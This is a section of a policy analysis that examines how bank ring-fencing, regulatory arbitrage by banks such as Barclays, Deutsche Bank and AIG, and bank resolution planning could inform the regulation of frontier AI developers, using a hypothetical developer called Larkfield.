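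The expected savings are small. The banks gave no figures, so the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026) calculated them from the Treasury's 2013 forecast that running the fence would cost £560 million to £1.7 billion a year at today's prices. The regulator estimated that the ban accounted for 5% to 10% of this, which gives a saving of £28 million to £170 million a year. The upper figure is 0.7% of what the ring-fenced banks spent on administration in 2025. If the Skeoch panel's figure for operating costs is more accurate, the saving would be less than £60 million.

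Duplicated offices and computers were thus a minor expense for the banks. The banks also told the regulator that ring-fencing made it harder to train staff, move them around and share expertise, and nobody has estimated that loss in money. For an AI developer, it could be the biggest drawback of ring-fencing. A law for Larkfield could copy the British compromise and ring-fence Larkfield Ireland's cash but not its engineers, so that the single pool of safety specialists described earlier could survive.

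### Side effects on lending and capital

Compliance costs don't include the effects of ring-fencing on customers and competitors. Two Bank of England economists, Chavaz and Elliott, first studied these effects in 2020 and have since published a fuller version, *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* (2026). They compared banks that had to restructure heavily with banks that hardly had to change. They also compared loans by date and length, since a two-year loan made in 2015 would be repaid before ring-fencing took effect, while a ten-year loan would still be outstanding afterwards. These comparisons help to separate the effect of ring-fencing from other changes affecting British banks in those years.

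Between 2010 and 2019, deposits were about 0.7 percentage points cheaper for banks than borrowing in the markets. Before the reform, a bank could use deposits to fund anything, but afterwards it could use them only inside the fence. *Separating deposit-taking from investment banking*, a blog post by Chavaz and Elliott, reports that the share of mortgages and similar assets funded by deposits rose by about 18 percentage points on average, while the share for assets outside the fence fell by about 45. On these figures, a £100,000 mortgage became about £126 a year cheaper to fund, and a £100 million loan to a large company became about £315,000 a year more expensive.

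The affected banks responded by lending more to home buyers and less to big companies. Household credit became cheaper, but the large banks also took mortgage business from smaller banks that the law did not cover, and those smaller banks turned to riskier mortgages. The Skeoch panel, however, thought that ring-fencing had at most a minor effect on mortgage pricing. It had less data from after 2019, and the pandemic had distorted that data.

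Something similar could happen in AI, though this is a guess. Once Larkfield had paid for European servers and staff, it would want enough customers to keep them busy. A developer with a tenth of its revenue might be unable to afford a European subsidiary, and would have to leave the market or sell through a company that had one. The law might then leave Europeans more dependent on a few models, which is the danger of monoculture that Goemans and colleagues describe.

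Ring-fencing also traps money in regional subsidiaries. *Bankers Without Borders*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Makarova, Ilyina and colleagues (2010), simulated a wave of bad loans in central, eastern and southern Europe. It calculated how much capital each of 25 large European banking groups with subsidiaries there would need if countries restricted transfers within the group to varying degrees. The groups needed substantially more capital under stricter ring-fencing.

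Suppose a bank's Romanian subsidiary needs €300 million after a bad year, while its Polish subsidiary has €120 million of profit and €80 million of spare capital. If the bank can move both to Romania, it has to find only €100 million elsewhere. If Poland lets the profit leave but keeps the capital, the bank has to find €180 million, and if Poland keeps both, it has to find the full €300 million. The money kept in Poland makes the Polish subsidiary safer, so Polish depositors get some benefit from the bank's extra cost.

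Experience in the euro area suggests that such fences can outlast the arrival of a common supervisor. The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks there since 2014, but their subsidiaries must still generally meet capital and cash requirements country by country. ECB supervisors have estimated that this prevents about €250 billion of cash and easily sold assets from moving freely between countries. The money is held in safe forms, so the banks lose only the extra return it could earn elsewhere, which would be €1.25 billion a year if that extra return were half a percentage point. Supervisors can waive the cash rules across borders, but banks have made little use of this, and governments are reluctant to relax the capital rules while each country insures its own depositors.

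An AI developer would have less to lose in this way because it can copy its weights, though not its chips. If a law reserved 10,000 chips in Dublin for European customers, Larkfield could not use them at night to test its next model in America.

### Amazon's German cloud and TikTok's American company

Technology companies have already built regional businesses that come closer to a ring-fenced AI subsidiary than any bank does. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026 for governments and firms that worry about American control. A German parent company and three German subsidiaries run it, with managing directors who are EU citizens. Amazon allows only staff who live in the EU to operate the cloud, and says it can keep running if it loses its connections to the rest of the world. In an extreme case, authorised European employees would have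 their own copy of the source code needed to maintain it.

Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in its separate European cloud by 2040, or a little under €500 million a year. Much of that pays for data centres that will earn money from European customers, so the separation itself costs less, though Amazon has not published the figure. Separation also burdens customers, who need separate accounts and get fewer services. The European cloud opened with about 90, while Amazon's ordinary cloud has more than 200.

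Amazon still owns the shares, and it chose this structure and can change it. An independent copy of the source code would let Europeans repair the cloud for some time, but new versions would still come mainly from engineers in America. Larkfield Ireland would have the same problem with a copy of the weights, and the problem would get worse once the model was out of date.

TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, went much further under pressure from the US government. In 2022 it created an American subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, to handle American users' data, and moved the data to servers run by Oracle, a US software company. The plan, known as Project Texas, also called for Oracle to inspect the app's source code. By March 2023 TikTok had spent about $1.5 billion on it, and the subsidiary had nearly 1,500 employees.

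American officials decided that ring-fencing TikTok was not enough. Its code ran to about 2 billion lines, which Oracle expected to take three years to review, and ByteDance's engineers in China would keep changing it. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The law barred a buyer from having a data-sharing agreement with ByteDance or cooperating with it on operating the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees.

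In January 2026 a new joint venture took over part of TikTok's American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, own 15% each, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The joint venture is responsible for American users' data, content moderation and the security of the algorithm, which it retrains on American data. ByteDance's side kept advertising and online shopping. OpenAI and Anthropic divide the work the opposite way, with their Irish companies handling sales and the parent companies handling safety.

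TikTok's arrangement shows that a company can move a safety function into a regional business at a cost in the low billions of dollars. It is weaker evidence about whether users are safer, because Washington's main fear was Chinese influence. A government that distrusts the parent company wants to cut the links between the parent's engineers and the subsidiary's, but one that fears accidents with an AI model should want those links to be strong so that the parent's engineers can help.

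### Models that reached Europe late

Smith's figures of 7% for Britain and 11% for the EU come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The researchers examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026, and used public sources to work out why some reached Europe late or never. About 26% of Meta's releases were late or missing in the EU and 15% in Britain, the worst record of the four companies.

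The study counts 68 delays and non-releases, and tentatively attributes 56 of them to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the biggest regulatory obstacle, especially its limits on training with personal data. This explains how Britain could have regulatory delays too, since it has no general AI law but has kept similar data protection rules since leaving the EU. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, though the AI Office could not yet enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

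Most of the delays affected lower-ranked models. Britain never waited for the model ranked highest in the world at the time. The EU waited for one, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which reached the web app there after 71 days but was available to developers from the first day. Delays became rarer over the years, and the four companies held back no public release in the first five months of 2026. The researchers suggest that American national security restrictions may now be the greater barrier. Euronews (2026) reports that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, still wanted European policymakers to consider the risk of regulatory delay.

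GovAI recorded when models became available, not accidents or what the companies did while Europeans waited, so none of this measures safety. A delay caused by a dispute over personal data leads to extra safety testing only if the developer chooses to do some. The delay may still protect Europeans by chance. If American users find a dangerous flaw on day 10 and the developer fixes it on day 14, Europeans who get the model on day 71 are never exposed to it. But a delay can also keep a good defensive tool from European hospitals while criminals elsewhere are already using it.

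The study is also a poor basis for predicting the effects of ring-fencing, because none of the delays came from a duty to set up a separate company. Delays fell as companies and regulators gained experience, which suggests that a new rule causes the most trouble at first. British banks had six years to comply with ring-fencing, according to the UK government (2022). ChatGPT did not exist six years before December 2026, so an AI developer with that much notice would be planning a subsidiary for products that nobody could yet describe. A developer with six months' notice might withdraw from Europe while it reorganised.

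### Four ways to weaken safety work

Nobody has ring-fenced an AI developer yet, so the effects on safety work can only be inferred. Much would depend on what the law prohibited.

Duplication is the easiest cost to estimate. Suppose Larkfield wants four specialists on duty at all times to deal with dangerous misuse. A week has 168 hours, and a person works about 34 of them after allowing for holidays, so each post needs five people and the rota needs 20. Larkfield can spread them over San Francisco, Dublin and Singapore so that hardly anyone works at night. If each region must be able to manage alone, each needs its own 20, or 60 altogether. At the $1 million a year that Thomas uses as a benchmark for a very good AI engineer, the extra 40 people would cost $40 million a year. Larkfield can pay that, but it may be unable to find 40 more people with the right skills, and could end up filling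 the rota with less skilled people.

Local approval can also delay fixes. Suppose somebody publishes a way past Larkfield's filters on a Monday, and engineers in San Francisco have a fix by Wednesday. If Larkfield Ireland's risk committee takes ten days to approve any change, Americans are exposed for two days and Europeans for twelve. During those ten days, an attacker could compare the two versions' answers to the same questions and learn where the European version was still weak. A law could let urgent fixes through at once and have the committee review them afterwards. But a developer will often regard its own fixes as urgent, so this exception would weaken the protection a regional team gives against a bad update.

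Once regions can approve changes separately, their safeguards will probably diverge. If Larkfield updates its filters every month, it needs 12 rounds of testing a year for a single worldwide version and 36 for three regional versions. Test results from one region would no longer show whether the model was safe in another. A determined user can also use a VPN to reach the version with the weakest safeguards, so the three sets together may protect the world against such users only as well as the weakest set does.

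Governments sometimes want different safeguards, though. Europeans might reasonably insist on stricter limits on manipulation, and Larkfield could learn from comparing the results across regions. If the stricter filter halved complaints and annoyed almost nobody, the company would have a good reason to adopt it everywhere.

Slower sharing of incident reports might do the most damage, because a new kind of attack often looks like a one-off at first. Suppose Larkfield opens an investigation after five similar reports, and each of its three regions receives one a week. A team that sees all the reports would start investigating in the second week, while regional teams that see only their own would wait until the fifth.

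Some obstacles to sharing safety information already exist. Reports about European users contain personal data, which Larkfield Ireland needs a legal basis to send to America. The American letter of June 2026 barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models, so under such an order the San Francisco office might be unable to tell the Dublin office how a model had failed. A ring-fence would add directors with their own legal duties, and their lawyers might want to read every report before it was sent. If legislators think of this in time, they could easily require the subsidiary to send safety reports to the parent and the regulator within, say, 24 hours, and forbid it to withhold them from other companies in the group as trade secrets.

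### Two teams looking for the same flaw

Separate teams could also make developers safer, because one may notice a flaw that the other missed. Suppose Larkfield's safety team misses 20% of the serious flaws in its models. If a second team in Dublin were equally good and its mistakes were independent of the first team's, only 4% of the flaws (20% of 20%) would get past both.

Separate teams tend to miss the same things. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were mostly very reliable, but several failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain. Some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and people with similar training make similar mistakes.

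Larkfield's numbers change a good deal on that assumption. Suppose each team misses 20% of all flaws, and half of those are flaws that no team could find with present methods. Each team then misses that 10% and, independently, a ninth of the other 90%, so the two teams together miss about 11%. Adding the Dublin team still nearly halves the missed flaws, but it helps much less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests.

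This assumes that Larkfield hires a second full team. If the law only made it split its existing team, each half would be weaker. Under the same assumptions, the two halves together would still miss fewer flaws than the original team as long as each missed less than 40% of them alone. That looks achievable when many people are trying to trick a model, but much less so when the work requires one large, expensive study of how the model works.

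A second team helps only if its findings can affect what the company does. Engineers in Dublin who discovered a flaw would need to tell their colleagues in San Francisco, or at least be able to keep the model off the European market. They would also need access before release and considerable freedom to choose what to test. They would still work for Larkfield, whose managers might not welcome a finding that delayed a launch.

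Huawei always owned its laboratory in Banbury, but the laboratory had some of this independence because the British government set terms for its staff, its oversight and the products it examined. A government that wants a second opinion on Larkfield's models could impose similar terms on a team in Dublin without requiring Larkfield Ireland to hold extra capital.

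## How firms avoid entity-based rules

A ring-fencing law is an entity-based rule, which applies to a company because of its legal form, size or place in a group. The more such a rule costs a company, the more the company gains from regulatory arbitrage, which here means reorganizing to escape the rule while running much the same business. Foreign banks in the United States did this both before and after the Federal Reserve's 2014 rule. AI developers could do some of it more cheaply than banks, since moving customers to another company in the group may require only new terms of use.

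### Barclays and Deutsche Bank

From 2001 the Federal Reserve let some foreign banks' American holding companies (the companies that own their American subsidiaries) operate with little capital of their own if the parent bank was strong. *Bank Capital Requirements* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that six of about 50 such companies had used the exemption at some point, and that one had run with negative capital on the regulators' risk-based measure. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, ended the exemption in July 2010 and gave the companies five years to comply.

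Barclays avoided American capital rules by giving up its main American company's registration as a bank holding company. The company had a capital ratio of 1.37% and would have needed 4%. Closing the gap would have taken $12 billion, according to Institutional Investor's *Foreign Banks Look To Skirt U.S. Capital Requirements*. GAO describes a restructuring in the autumn of 2010 that fits Barclays, though it doesn't name the bank. One holding company had owned a small bank, a broker-dealer and several other firms, and the capital rules for bank holding companies covered all of them because it owned a bank. The parent then put the small bank under one company and everything else under another, which fell outside those rules because it owned no bank.

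Suppose Alder, the Toronto bank, had an American company with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, of which its small bank held $10 billion. If the company had to hold capital equal to 4% of its risk-weighted assets, it would need $8 billion. After a split like this one, the part that still owned the bank would need $400 million. The broker-dealer would still have to meet the securities regulator's own capital rules, but no capital requirement would cover the American business as a whole.

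Deutsche Bank did much the same with Taunus, its main American company, which had $355 billion of assets at the end of 2011. Treasury & Risk (2012) cites an internal estimate that Taunus might need almost $20 billion to comply with the rules for American banks. Taunus lost its holding-company status on 1 February 2012, which Reuters' *Deutsche Bank changes legal status of US unit* describes as a way to avoid injecting billions.

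Deutsche Bank said that its regulated American units had always had appropriate capital. In Risk.net's *Deutsche restructures Taunus to avoid unnecessary capital movement*, a banking source denied that the bank was evading the rules and said it wanted to avoid putting billions into a company that had no use for them. That fairly describes the bank's interest, but the same argument would excuse almost any bank from holding local capital, which by design sits idle until something goes wrong. Barclays acknowledged that it had acted partly to sidestep the requirement. UBS and Credit Suisse didn't need to restructure because neither had an American holding company.

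Cooley and Schoenholtz (2012) argued in *How Shape-Shifting Banks Foil Dodd-Frank Act* that financial regulation should follow what a company does and ignore its legal form. The Federal Reserve's Tarullo made a similar complaint that November, saying that the strength of America's capital rules for large foreign banks depended on how the banks chose to structure themselves. According to American Banker's *Fed's Tarullo to Barclays and Deutsche Bank*, the newspapers took his speech as a thinly veiled rebuke to the two banks.

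The Federal Reserve's draft rule, *Enhanced Prudential Standards and Early Remediation Requirements for Foreign Banking Organizations* (2012), called for a single American holding company. Capital standards would apply to that company even if it owned no bank, so splitting off the bank would no longer avoid them. The rearrangement gained only about a year, since the old exemption would have lasted until July 2015 anyway and the new requirement took effect in July 2016.

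### Moving assets to branches and abroad

The new rule still left a gap, because the holding company did not have to include branches. The Federal Reserve expected some banks to use this gap and, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, planned to watch closely for assets moving from subsidiaries to branches.

Banks moved assets in response to the 2014 US rule on holding companies. *The new US intermediate holding companies* (2018), a Bank for International Settlements paper by Lawrence Kreicher and Robert McCauley, compared banks that had to create a holding company under the rule with banks that already had one and therefore had less to gain from moving assets. Between the third quarters of 2016 and 2017, the new holding companies shrank by about $100 billion, or 10%, while the assets of the established group did not change.

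Some of that business seems to have gone to American branches. From the end of 2015 to September 2017, branch assets grew by 16% at the banks with new holding companies and by 6% at the others, a difference worth $58 billion. Some also seems to have gone abroad. Banks from the countries with new holding companies booked 24% of their claims on Americans internationally in 2014 and 33% in 2017, while the share for the comparison countries rose from 43% to 45%.

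*Foreign banks' asset reallocation* (2021), by Federal Reserve economists Paligorova and Temesvary, found a similar result in regulatory data on individual banks. Relative to banks that already had a holding company, those that had to set one up increased their branch assets by about 27% and cut assets subject to the rule by about 20%. The average bank in the sample had roughly $69 billion in branches and $188 billion in subsidiaries. At that size, the two effects would add about $18 billion to the branches and remove about $38 billion from the subsidiaries. On this rough estimate, about half of the assets that left the subsidiaries moved to U.S. branches, and the rest went abroad or were shed.

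The economists call the pattern "consistent with regulatory arbitrage", and the evidence supports little more than that. They had data on only 14 banks, and some European banks were retreating from America for other reasons. Kreicher and McCauley add that the banks in their comparison group did more ordinary lending and faced lower capital surcharges. The shift also didn't do the damage one might expect. The new holding companies cut their trading assets by $50 billion but kept roughly the same amount in corporate bonds, the market people worried about most.

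The Federal Reserve's draft rule partly addressed the risk that banks would move assets from subsidiaries to branches. The test for whether a bank had to create a holding company ignored branches, but the test for stricter rules on cash and risk management counted all of the bank's American assets, including those in branches. A bank that moved $20 billion from a subsidiary to a branch would therefore escape some capital requirements but remain subject to the cash rules.

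### Staying below the threshold

Other banks got smaller. Société Générale, the French bank, was above the 2014 rule's $50 billion threshold on 30 June 2015 and below it by the end of the year, according to BIS. It was one of five banks on the Federal Reserve's list of 17 likely candidates that did not have to form a holding company. Royal Bank of Scotland was another, but it had already promised its main owner, the British Treasury, that it would shrink. Deutsche Bank stayed above the threshold, though its new holding company reported $203 billion in assets in 2016, compared with Taunus's $355 billion five years earlier.

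A size threshold needs a safeguard against firms that shrink temporarily to avoid it. The Federal Reserve proposed to average a bank's assets over four quarters and to stop covering a bank only after it had stayed below the threshold for four quarters in a row. Suppose a bank has $60 billion of American subsidiary assets for three quarters, then sells enough to report $30 billion in the fourth. Its average is $52.5 billion, so the rule still covers it.

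Averaging doesn't catch a bank that shrinks permanently, and perhaps it shouldn't. If Société Générale really did less business in America, it posed less risk to American markets. The threshold fails only when the business continues somewhere that isn't counted.

### AIG's choice of supervisor

In 1999 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which regulated savings banks, granted a savings bank charter to the insurer American International Group (AIG). Because AIG owned the bank, the OTS supervised the entire holding company, even though the bank later held only $1.1 billion of the group's $1 trillion in assets, or about 0.1%.

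AIG's trouble came from AIG Financial Products, a part of the group that did much of its business in London. It sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller takes a fee and promises to pay if a loan or bond goes bad. By the end of 2005 it had $80 billion of these commitments, which the parent fully guaranteed. The swaps resembled insurance, but a 2000 federal law had removed them from insurance regulation, and New York's insurance superintendent told the Senate Banking Committee that no state regulated the unit. When mortgages failed and buyers demanded cash, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to lend AIG $85 billion in September 2008.

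The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis concluded that AIG practiced regulatory arbitrage by building a business in an unregulated product, placing much of it in London and choosing a weak federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The inquiry's findings, reprinted in Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011), say the OTS could not supervise such a company and did not understand that it had to oversee the whole group. According to an NPR report carried by LAist, the OTS was weak partly because American banks could choose their regulator and it depended on fees from the institutions that chose it.

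Michael Finn, a regional director at the OTS, defended the agency before a congressional panel in *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010). He pointed out that AIG Financial Products was operating long before the OTS arrived, that the law told the agency to protect the savings bank, and that other supervisors were responsible for about 85% of AIG, measured by allocated capital. AIG also lost a great deal of cash by lending out securities that belonged to its regulated insurance companies. These are good reasons to doubt that a better OTS alone would have saved AIG. Oversight was also divided among regulators in more than 100 countries, each of which saw only part of the company.

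The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the OTS and moved supervision of its holding companies to the Federal Reserve. It also created a council that could place large financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision even if they owned no bank. In July 2012, *AIG Remains in TARP Mini Book*, a bailout watchdog's booklet, noted that AIG's non-insurance business had gone more than two years without a group-wide banking regulator. The council did not designate AIG until 2013, and released it in 2017.

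AIG's history shows a risk in proposals for governments to accept each other's approvals of AI models. The EU required foreign financial groups to have adequate supervision at home, and in January 2007 it accepted supervision by the US Office of Thrift Supervision as equivalent to its own. AIG collapsed 20 months later. A European regulator that accepted an American body's test results would need a way to check that the body could test models competently.

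Thomas proposes an industry regulator with compulsory membership, which would prevent developers from shopping around for another. A charge on companies that provide computing would fund it, so no single developer could threaten to take its fees elsewhere.

### How an AI developer could do it

Suppose a European law required any developer whose European company took in more than €1 billion a year to ring-fence that company and give it €200 million of capital. Larkfield Ireland takes in €1.5 billion. Larkfield could respond in several ways that would leave Europeans using much the same technology.

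| What Larkfield does | Why the law stops applying | What would still reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Moves its contracts to San Francisco and serves Europe from Oregon | Larkfield Ireland has little revenue | Duties based on where customers are |
| Sells through cloud companies | Larkfield Ireland's direct sales fall below €1 billion | Counting sales through every channel; duties on resellers |
| Licenses the model to an unrelated European firm | The firm isn't part of the Larkfield group | Duties on whoever runs the model and whoever supplies it |
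| Publishes the weights | Others run the model, and Larkfield may earn nothing from it | Duties on the firms that host or deploy it |
| Keeps its strongest model for internal use | Nobody in Europe buys it | Supervision of the laboratory itself |

The cheapest option is to serve Europe from abroad, much as the banks booked assets overseas. OpenAI moved its European customers to Dublin in 2024 through new terms of use, and Larkfield could move its own back the same way. Larkfield would lose some advantages, such as dealing mainly with one data protection authority, and some business customers would object if their data left Europe.

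Selling through cloud companies costs more. Larkfield would have to shift at least €500 million of sales, and if the resellers kept 20%, it would lose €100 million a year. The ring-fence might cost €60 million a year, including €40 million for duplicate staff and a 10% return for investors on the €200 million, so Larkfield would do better to comply. But if Larkfield Ireland already booked €600 million of sales made through cloud companies, Larkfield could get under the threshold without moving any customers, by signing new contracts under which the cloud companies booked those sales.

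Licensing to an unrelated firm comes closest to what Barclays did, because the same activity continues under a different kind of company. Technology companies already use this structure, as Microsoft does in China, where the Chinese company 21Vianet operates its cloud. A European licensee might have enough capital to compensate victims, but its staff would know less about the model than the people who trained it. Larkfield could keep control of prices, filters and updates through the contract without owning any of the licensee.

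Publishing the weights would give away the product Larkfield sells, so only a developer with little European income would do it to escape a ring-fence. Internal use is a more plausible way to avoid the rule. A ring-fence on sales gives developers slightly more reason to keep their strongest model private, use it to write software or design drugs, and sell those instead. Internal deployment already gets little oversight, and a rule based on the size of the European business could shift more of the risk there.

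### China's line between sending a model and renting it out

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The main targets are top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The controls would apply when a company transferred a listed model abroad, licensed it there or deployed it on foreign servers. Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would be exempt, even if the underlying model was listed, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Open-source releases would get automatic licences.

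A Chinese developer that wants to sell a listed model to a hospital in Hamburg has three options. It could install the model on a server in Germany, which would need a licence. It could run the model in Shanghai and answer the hospital's questions over the internet, which would not. Or it could publish the weights under an automatic licence and let a German company install them. The hospital gets similar answers in all three cases, so the developer has good reason to choose one of the last two.

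The distinction makes sense for Beijing, which wants to keep control of the technology but doesn't mind selling the service. American officials long took a similar view of remote access to software. The open-source exemption is odder, since publishing the weights gives away far more of the technology than running a server in Frankfurt does. Chinese developers have won many foreign users by publishing their models, which probably explains the exemption.

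European ring-fencing would require the developer to keep a copy of the model, and the staff to run it, inside the EU. The Chinese draft makes that arrangement the hardest to get approved and favours a remote service that sends patients' data to Shanghai. If both rules applied, a developer that could not get a Chinese licence would have to leave Europe, break one of them or publish the weights.

Ministers could still change the draft, whose comment period ended on 15 November, but the export system is already in use. ChinaTechNews reports that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have registered to release models openly and license them for overseas use.

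### Counting the whole group

American states have tried to stop developers from using their corporate structure to avoid regulation. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.

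Suppose Larkfield put all its training into a new company, Larkfield Research, with no customers, and left $5 billion of sales in Larkfield, Inc. Larkfield Research would still be a large frontier developer because California counts the two companies together. If California counted each company alone, Larkfield Research would have no revenue and Larkfield, Inc. would have trained nothing, so neither would qualify. A European ring-fencing law would need a similar clause, or Larkfield could divide its €1.5 billion of European sales between companies in Dublin and Paris and keep both below €1 billion.

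New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's approach, using the same $500 million threshold and counting affiliates in the same way. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and probably counts affiliates too, though that depends on the exact wording of its definitions.

Affiliate clauses depend on control, but a contract can send a model's revenue to a company that doesn't count as the developer's affiliate. For example, a laboratory might sell its model only through a cloud company that owns 30% of its shares. Customers pay the cloud company $3 billion a year for the model, and the laboratory receives $400 million. Unless 30% counts as control, the laboratory falls below the $500 million revenue threshold, even though its model earns six times that amount.

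Revenue is also a poor measure of a laboratory that doesn't sell anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A company like that could train a very powerful model, use it only internally and stay below the threshold indefinitely. Even a company whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

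The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 avoided this delay by counting spending on computing for training, with a threshold of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would also avoid it, because it counts research spending, including what is planned for the current year.

Companies might also split a model's training between them. One could train a model with 6 × 10^25 calculations and sell it to an unrelated company, which trains it with another 6 × 10^25. The total, 1.2 × 10^26, is above California's threshold. But California's definition of a developer also refers to the computing that the company itself used, so each company could argue that it stayed below. A court might well reject this argument, but a ruling would take time.

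An affiliate clause, even when it works, decides only whether the law applies. Larkfield Research would be responsible for the duties and the fines, which in California can reach $1 million per violation, while the money stayed with its parent, Larkfield, Inc. EU competition law often lets the Commission collect fines from the parent as well, and a European ring-fencing law could borrow both that rule and the practice of counting affiliates.

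No list of definitions will anticipate every structure, so Thomas would let the regulator designate individual companies "plainly structured to evade the rules", as well as those above a general threshold. This power could have dealt with Barclays' split within months, while the Federal Reserve's general rule took until 2016. But it would also give officials wide discretion over individual companies, and the US government issued its June 2026 order against Anthropic with very little review. The power would be easier to accept if the regulator had to publish its reasons and the company could appeal quickly to a court.

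## Planning for a developer's failure or shutdown

A ring-fence has to hold when the parent company fails. Since the 2008 crisis, bank regulators have required large banks to prepare a living will, a plan for closing, selling or restructuring the bank without stopping the services that other people depend on. AI developers' published safety frameworks mostly deal with dangerous models and include little about what happens to a developer's models if it runs out of money.

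### What a living will contains

Suppose Alder, the Toronto bank, handles card payments for most of the shops in Lisbon. Its living will would list that service as a critical function, meaning one whose sudden loss would hurt people who have never dealt with Alder. A department that trades shares for hedge funds might be far bigger and still not be listed.

The plan also needs to show which legal company does what, because courts close individual companies, and one line of business may depend on several. For example, the shops might have contracts with Alder Portugal, while Alder in Toronto owns the payment software and a third company in Dublin employs the people who repair it. If the Toronto company goes bankrupt, the card machines could stop working even though Alder Portugal has plenty of money.

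Contracts can protect the links between subsidiaries. The Dublin company can promise to keep working for Alder Portugal at a set price if another part of the group fails, and outside suppliers can agree not to cancel just because the authorities have stepped in. Regulators call this operational continuity. Lehman's London company had no such contracts when its New York parent stopped sending cash.

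The bank and its regulators then choose whether to act only on the Toronto parent or let each country deal with its own subsidiary, the two strategies that Bolton and Oehmke modelled.

Finally, somebody has to check the plan. American banks write their own plans, known as living wills, and regulators can reject a plan, demand more capital and eventually force the bank to sell businesses. In the summer of 2014, regulators rejected the plans of all eleven of the biggest banks, according to the campaign group Better Markets. Most scholars who discussed living wills thought they would not end the need for bailouts, but Suska's *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* (2017) defends them as a pragmatic reform.

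### Silicon Valley Bank in two countries

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, filed its first plan for its own failure in December 2022 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits. Its parent company did not have to file the wider plan required of the largest groups, because regulators had exempted American banks of its size in 2019. On 9 March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. The authorities closed the bank the next morning, three months after it had filed its plan, which left hardly enough time for anyone to review it.

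On the Sunday after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the US government promised to protect its depositors in full, including those above the insurance limit. The promise did not cover depositors at the bank's Cayman Islands branch, who were treated as ordinary creditors. First Citizens bought most of the business two weeks later, and the FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion.

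The British business had been a branch too until August 2022, when it became a subsidiary. On Friday 10 March the Bank of England announced plans to put the subsidiary into insolvency, explaining that the company had no critical functions. Over the weekend British technology firms warned that they would not be able to pay their staff. By Monday morning the Bank had used its legal powers to transfer the whole company to HSBC for £1. Customers kept all their money and taxpayers paid nothing. The Treasury also had to exempt the company from Britain's own ring-fencing rules so that HSBC's retail bank could lend to it freely.

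Having a British subsidiary clearly helped when Silicon Valley Bank failed, because the Bank of England could sell a company with its own loans and deposits without American permission. British customers did much better than those in the Cayman Islands. But the subsidiary's capital did not save it. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits even though HSBC, which bought the company for £1, expected it to have about £1.4 billion of shareholders' funds. It also mattered that HSBC already knew how to manage deposits and loans to small companies.

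The worrying part of copying this method is the list of critical functions, because regulators can misjudge what belongs on it. The Bank of England decided on a Friday that Silicon Valley Bank's UK subsidiary performed no critical functions, then spent the weekend arranging its rescue. No single customer was important to the country, but thousands of them would have missed payroll in the same week. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) notes that the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and two other American banks that spring showed that banks outside the official list of globally important banks can still be systemic. The importance of an AI developer's customers may be just as hard to judge from outside, because few people know which model a hospital's software runs on.

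### Credit Suisse's unused plan

Credit Suisse had done much more planning. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, gave the bank full marks for resolution planning in its review of 2022 plans, published in April 2023 (Al Arabiya, *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says*, 2023). By then the government had arranged for UBS to take over the bank.

FINMA had begun serious preparations the previous summer. According to its *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), 70 people from foreign authorities joined a live exercise in November 2022, and Credit Suisse supplied good data. By Sunday 19 March 2023 the papers for a restructuring were ready to sign. FINMA would have acted only on the parent company. It would have wiped out the shareholders and turned certain bonds into shares, adding about CHF 73 billion of capital. It had also lined up a new chairman. Late on Saturday,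 foreign regulators had told FINMA that they saw no obstacle apart from a complication over American securities law.

FINMA gives several reasons for choosing the UBS takeover instead:

- It preferred a private deal to government orders, as a rule.
- It expected a takeover to restore confidence at once, and doubted that an official restructuring would.
- Nobody had ever restructured a global bank in this way, and markets were already nervous.
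- If the takeover failed, the bonds would still be there to protect creditors. If the restructuring failed, only bankruptcy was left.

The plan was also designed for a bank that had lost too much money, but Credit Suisse was running out of cash because customers were withdrawing their deposits, and converting bonds into shares does not bring in cash. Either route needed huge central bank loans under emergency law. FINMA had assumed it would have two to four weeks to finish its preparations, but it had only a few days.

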